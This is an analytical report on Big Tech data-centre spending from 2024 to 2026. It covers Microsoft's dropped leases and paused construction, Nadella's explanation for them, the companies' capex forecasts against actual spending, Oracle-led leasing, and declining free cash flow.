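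Construction delays could well explain why Microsoft dropped some of the leases. Ed Socia of the research firm datacenterHawk told Bloomberg that cloud companies were switching to projects they could open sooner after finding that labor, equipment or power would take longer than planned. That is consistent with TheFly's summary, in which Microsoft was still looking for space in markets where it already operated. Delays are a poor explanation for Microsoft's freeze on building its own data centers, because SemiAnalysis found that many of those sites had already secured power and all the necessary approvals.

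Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the February report showed "business as usual" for a company spending $80 billion a year, and said many of the leases "were never officially signed". Microsoft's investor relations staff had told him there was "no specific change to our capacity strategy that we would flag", according to TipRanks' *“Business as Usual” Says Analyst as Microsoft (MSFT) Responds to Data Center Culling Claim*. Google's 2024 retreat supports Klein's view, since it involved far more signed space than TD Cowen's first report on Microsoft. But he was writing before the 2 GW figure, the Ohio halt and SemiAnalysis's account of the frozen construction. Routine adjustment can explain a few hundred megawatts, but it is a poor description of the market's biggest tenant nearly ceasing to sign leases while also halting construction of its own buildings.

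### Whether DeepSeek caused the pause

DeepSeek-R1 can't have been the original cause, because the pullback began before its release. SemiAnalysis places the leasing freeze after June 2024, seven months before R1, and says it told clients about abandoned leases on December 17, before even DeepSeek-V3 came out. The client note isn't public, but other evidence supports this timeline. TD Cowen independently described Microsoft as the most active tenant in 2023 and the first half of 2024, and Microsoft disclosed the Wisconsin pause in December.

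DeepSeek could have played a smaller role. In January 2025 the city of Heath, Ohio, was still signing agreements for roads and water lines to serve Microsoft's site. Microsoft told local officials in late March that it was stopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Data Center Pause Caught Ohio Officials by Surprise* (2025). The second Wisconsin pause and some of the canceled leases also came after R1's release. If cheaper models influenced any of Microsoft's decisions, these are the most likely ones, but nobody at the company gave DeepSeek as the reason.

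Nadella came closest to linking the dropped leases and paused projects to DeepSeek on April 30, when he said that reasoning models had changed what data centers needed to do. He credited OpenAI with pioneering that work and DeepSeek with adding to it. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so Microsoft could have learned about the change before R1 came out.

### The dispute over whether it was a mistake

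In November 2025, Nadella defended the pause at length in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel asked why Microsoft had let go of sites that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle then took. Nadella acknowledged the pause and said, "We just course-corrected". That is hard to reconcile with what his investor relations staff had told Klein in February.

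He gave three main reasons. Microsoft didn't want to be "a hoster for one company", because an AI developer as large as OpenAI would eventually run its own data centers. It needed capacity in many countries, partly because European rules restrict sending data to places like Texas. And each new generation of Nvidia chips needs different power and cooling, so a company that builds several gigawatts at once may be stuck with one generation for four or five years. He had already made the point about location in April, so it is less likely that he thought of it afterward.

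Dylan Patel reasonably replied that Microsoft could have built the 3.5 GW for its own cloud customers and products, without giving any of it to OpenAI. Nadella answered that he might want to build it in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates instead, and spread it over more years. That explains why he would change the plan, but building elsewhere and later does little for customers who were waiting in 2025 and 2026, when Microsoft's own paused data centers were supposed to open. By then Microsoft was renting computing power from smaller specialist companies, and SemiAnalysis pointed out that reselling rented chips earns less than running one's own.

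SemiAnalysis's harshest criticism was that Microsoft had lost OpenAI's business partly because it built data centers too slowly. Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and was operating there by September 2025, when the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site, begun earlier, still wasn't running. Oracle had since signed contracts with OpenAI worth over $420 billion. SemiAnalysis expected these to yield about $150 billion of gross profit over five years, or $30 billion a year. It said this would have raised Microsoft's gross profit of $194 billion by more than 18%, but $30 billion is about 15% of $194 billion.

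That profit also depends on OpenAI paying for everything it ordered. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that with all of those contracts, OpenAI would have made up close to half of the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years. It also acknowledged that Oracle's return on its AI investment was about 20%, compared with 35% to 40% for Microsoft as a whole. Nadella was turning down a large but less profitable business that relied on a single customer, and whether he was right depends largely on whether OpenAI can pay Oracle.

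## What the companies spent after the two scares

All four hyperscalers spent more in 2025 than in 2024. Their combined capex rose 66%, from $251 billion to $416 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth annual count by the investor Charles Fitzgerald. His 2024 total is higher than the $230 billion they paid in cash because it includes finance leases, mostly Microsoft's.

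### Forecasts and results for 2025

Meta and Microsoft had published spending plans before the selloff of January 27, 2025. Alphabet and Amazon gave theirs within two weeks after it.

| Company and period | First figure | Before or after January 27 | Revisions | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | About $105B (February 6) | After | About $118B (July 31), about $125B (October 30) | About $128B |
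| Alphabet, 2025 | About $75B (February 4) | After | About $85B (July 23), $91–93B (October 29) | $91.4B |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65B (January 24) | Before | $64–72B (April 30), $66–72B (July 30), $70–72B (October 29) | $72.2B |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | About $80B (January 3) | Before | None | About $88B |
| Microsoft, calendar 2025 | No forecast | – | – | $118B |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $50 billion, or roughly a fifth, more in 2025 than they first forecast. None of them lowered its forecast during the year.

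Amazon's first two figures are implied by its quarterly spending. On the February call, Jassy said the $26.3 billion spent in the December 2024 quarter was a fair guide to the company's quarterly rate in 2025, which implies about $105 billion for the year. In July, Amazon expected to keep spending at the June quarter's rate of $31.4 billion. Its forecasts exclude finance leases; including them, Platformonomics puts the 2025 total at $134.7 billion. Platformonomics' totals for Alphabet and Meta match the companies' own reports.

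Microsoft's $80 billion was for AI data centers, while the $88 billion is all of its capital spending in the same fiscal year, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Zuckerberg had announced Meta's spending range three days before the selloff, and Meta (2025) repeated it two days after. Alphabet's forecast came eight days after the selloff and was 29% above the $58 billion Wall Street expected, according to Deccan Herald's *Google parent Alphabet plans $75 billion capital expenditures this year* (2025). Alphabet's shares fell 9% in late trading, partly because of disappointing cloud revenue.

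Alphabet attributed its July increase mainly to demand from cloud customers. It was buying more servers, receiving some of them sooner and building data centers faster (Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025)). Signed contracts support that explanation. The cloud division's backlog, which is work customers had ordered but Alphabet hadn't yet delivered, grew from $106 billion in June 2025 to $155 billion in September, when the company raised its forecast again (Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025)). The backlog reached $240 billion by December.

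Some of the extra spending covered higher prices rather than more capacity. Meta attributed its April increase partly to more expensive hardware, and higher prices were a bigger factor in 2026.

### Microsoft's dip in early 2025

Microsoft's capex fell from $22.6 billion in the December 2024 quarter to $21.4 billion in the March 2025 quarter, when investors were reading about its dropped leases. This was the company's first quarterly decline since the September 2022 quarter, according to CIO Dive (2025). On the April earnings call, Hood attributed the decline to "normal variability from the timing of delivery of data center leases" (Microsoft).

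The accounts are consistent with her explanation. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment rose from $15.8 billion to $16.7 billion between those two quarters, so the decline was entirely in capex that Microsoft doesn't pay for at once, largely finance leases. The leases it had abandoned are an unlikely cause, since SemiAnalysis expected most of that space to open in 2027 or later. But TD Cowen had also reported that Microsoft was deferring some existing leases, and a few of those could have contributed.

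Meta's capex fell more in the same quarter, by about 8%, from $14.8 billion to $13.7 billion. Amazon's fell from $26.3 billion to $24.3 billion. Meta raised its forecast for the year on the same day it reported its decline, so a single weak quarter was poor evidence of a change of plan.

| Quarter ending | Microsoft's capex, including finance leases |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $22.6B |
| March 2025 | $21.4B |
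| June 2025 | $24.2B |
| September 2025 | $34.9B |
| December 2025 | $37.5B |
| March 2026 | About $34B or less (implied) |
| June 2026 | $41B |
| September 2026 | $45.2B |

In January 2025, Hood told investors to expect two more quarters at about the December quarter's level, or roughly $45 billion in total. Microsoft spent $45.6 billion over those two quarters, so the pause had no visible effect on its capex in that period.

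The March 2026 figure is Microsoft's forecast for calendar 2026 minus its spending in the two reported quarters and the more than $50 billion it expects to spend in the last quarter. It implies a second dip, which Hood predicted in January 2026 and again attributed to the timing of leases.

In January 2025, Hood said Microsoft's capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. This was the closest any of the four companies came to announcing restraint. She repeated the forecast in April and reversed it in October, when she said growth would instead be faster. Platformonomics wrongly places the reversal a quarter after the January forecast. Capex rose by roughly 65% in fiscal 2026, compared with 58% the year before.

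Hood also kept pushing back the date when she expected Microsoft to have enough capacity. By April 2025 it had already slipped past June. In July she expected shortages until December, and in October until at least June 2026. When Microsoft (2026) reported its December 2025 quarter, demand still exceeded supply, although the company had added nearly 1 GW that quarter. In October 2026, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

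Microsoft's sales are consistent with its claim that it had more customers than it could serve, though any company has good reason to say that. Azure revenue grew 33% year over year in the March 2025 quarter, 39% in the December quarter and 48% in the September 2026 quarter. Microsoft may have caused some of the shortage itself. SemiAnalysis says the company froze 1.5 GW of its own construction that was due in 2025 and 2026, which equals four or five months of additions at Microsoft's late-2025 pace.

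### Record leasing, mostly by Oracle

TD Cowen, the brokerage that had reported Microsoft's canceled leases, counted 7.4 GW of new US data center leases in the third quarter of 2025, more than the 7 GW it had counted in all of 2024, according to CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth* (2025). Deals for another 10.2 GW were under discussion.

Oracle signed 5.4 GW of the 7.4 GW, largely to serve OpenAI. Google leased about 600 MW, Amazon 300 MW and Meta 200 MW. Fluidstack, a smaller company that supplies computing to Anthropic, ranked third, between Google and Amazon. The record depended on Oracle and, to a great extent, on OpenAI as its customer. Without Oracle, the total was 2 GW, about the same as the quarterly average for the first half of 2025, which included Oracle.

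Microsoft wasn't among the large tenants that CRE Daily named for the quarter, and its accounts also point to a long gap in signing new leases. In June 2024, about when SemiAnalysis says the freeze began, Microsoft had $108.4 billion of finance leases that had not yet started, not counting operating leases. A year later, the total, including operating leases, was $92.7 billion. Microsoft's property under finance leases grew by almost $22 billion that year as leases began. That is enough to explain the fall without any large cancellations, but it also means that Microsoft signed too few new leases to replace those that had started.

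By June 2026, Microsoft's uncommenced leases had jumped to $329.1 billion, more than three and a half times the total a year earlier (BTW Media). SemiAnalysis estimated in August 2026 that the company had contracted about 10 GW that year, nearly three times the 3.5 GW it had paused. The two figures are roughly compatible. At a rent of $150 million a year for each 100 MW, 15-year leases on 10 GW would cost $225 billion, and Microsoft's uncommenced total rose by $236 billion. This comparison checks only the order of magnitude, because the rent is a round number and the two periods only partly overlap.

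One of Microsoft's 2026 leases is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle was already running data centers for OpenAI.

### 2026: higher forecasts and late deliveries

The four companies spent $128 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Platformonomics (2026), and more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated on October 30 that the later figure was 84% higher than a year earlier. The companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, well above their total for all of 2025.

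| Company | 2026 forecast in January–February | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200B | $220B | $220B |
| Alphabet | $175–185B | $195–205B | $195–205B |
| Meta | $115–135B | $130–145B | $135–145B |
| Microsoft | Over $140B (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175B | $170B |
| Total | About $645B at the midpoints | $720–745B | $720–740B |

Microsoft's row understates how much its plans grew, because its July figure would have been about $190 billion without the change in lease accounting.

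The $5 billion cut in October was a real delay in spending. It roughly matches the September quarter's shortfall, which Hood blamed on late deliveries by outside suppliers, so Microsoft apparently doesn't expect to catch up by the end of December. Only Microsoft knows how much of the delay its suppliers caused, but with Azure growing by 48%, a shortage of customers is a much less likely reason.

Higher prices account for some of the growth in these forecasts. When Meta raised its range to $125–145 billion in the spring, it cited mainly higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, additional data center costs (Meta (2026)). A dollar of capex may therefore buy less hardware than it did at the start of 2026, and the increase in spending would then overstate the increase in capacity.

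Capex can also leave out some data center construction. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost a total of $41 billion. Most of the construction money comes from other investors and doesn't appear in Meta's capex. Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

To reach their 2026 forecasts, the four companies would have to spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the December quarter. Alphabet would need to spend at least $63 billion, up from $51.4 billion in the September quarter, and Meta at least $49 billion, up from $34.9 billion. Those are steep increases, and suppliers are already running late. If the results due in early 2027 show less spending than forecast, late deliveries could again be the reason.

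Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. That would be about 37% more than the 2026 forecasts, or half the growth rate expected for 2026.

### Falling free cash flow

The companies are less and less able to fund this spending from the cash their operations bring in. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is that cash minus capex, fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. More than half of the drop came in the final quarter, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in.

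Amazon's position changed the most. Its free cash flow over 12 months fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that it would be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity required investing sooner and "we can fund this plan". Alphabet's free cash flow for the September quarter was negative $9.1 billion, though that included a European Commission fine and inventory for AI chips it is selling to other companies.

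The decline is recent for Alphabet, whose free cash flow rose slightly in 2025, to $73.3 billion (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026)). Meta's free cash flow had already fallen from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025, and it borrowed almost $30 billion in the last quarter of 2025, roughly doubling its long-term debt (Meta (2026)). Microsoft is in better shape, with cash flow well above expectations in the September 2026 quarter, while some of its rivals were relying more on outside financing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

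A company pays for a data center up front and earns revenue from it for years, so any business that expands this fast will spend more cash than it brings in. Negative free cash flow therefore doesn't show that the investments are bad. Cloud sales have grown alongside the spending, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the September 2026 quarter.

But a lot of the expected revenue depends on a few AI developers. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted commercial business that it had not yet recorded as revenue, and about 45% of it, some $280 billion, came from OpenAI. Nadella had defended the pause by saying he didn't want Microsoft to host just one company, yet OpenAI's commitment was still by far the largest. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for that capacity.

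Meta's spending is harder to judge because it has no large cloud business renting out computing power. Its AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this would make it profitable once its revenue has grown. Meta now cites cheaper AI as a reason to spend on data centers, while investors in January 2025 saw it as a threat to that spending.

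Investors have become less patient with high spending. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a single day after its October 2026 results, not far below Nvidia's $593 billion loss in the DeepSeek selloff. Investors were also worried about Google's search revenue, whose growth had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter.

Alphabet would now find it difficult to cut spending quickly, which limits how far it could follow Hood's advice for a fall in demand, "you just slow down". At the end of September 2026 it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments cover several years and include energy and inventory as well as data center equipment, so they aren't a forecast of capex.
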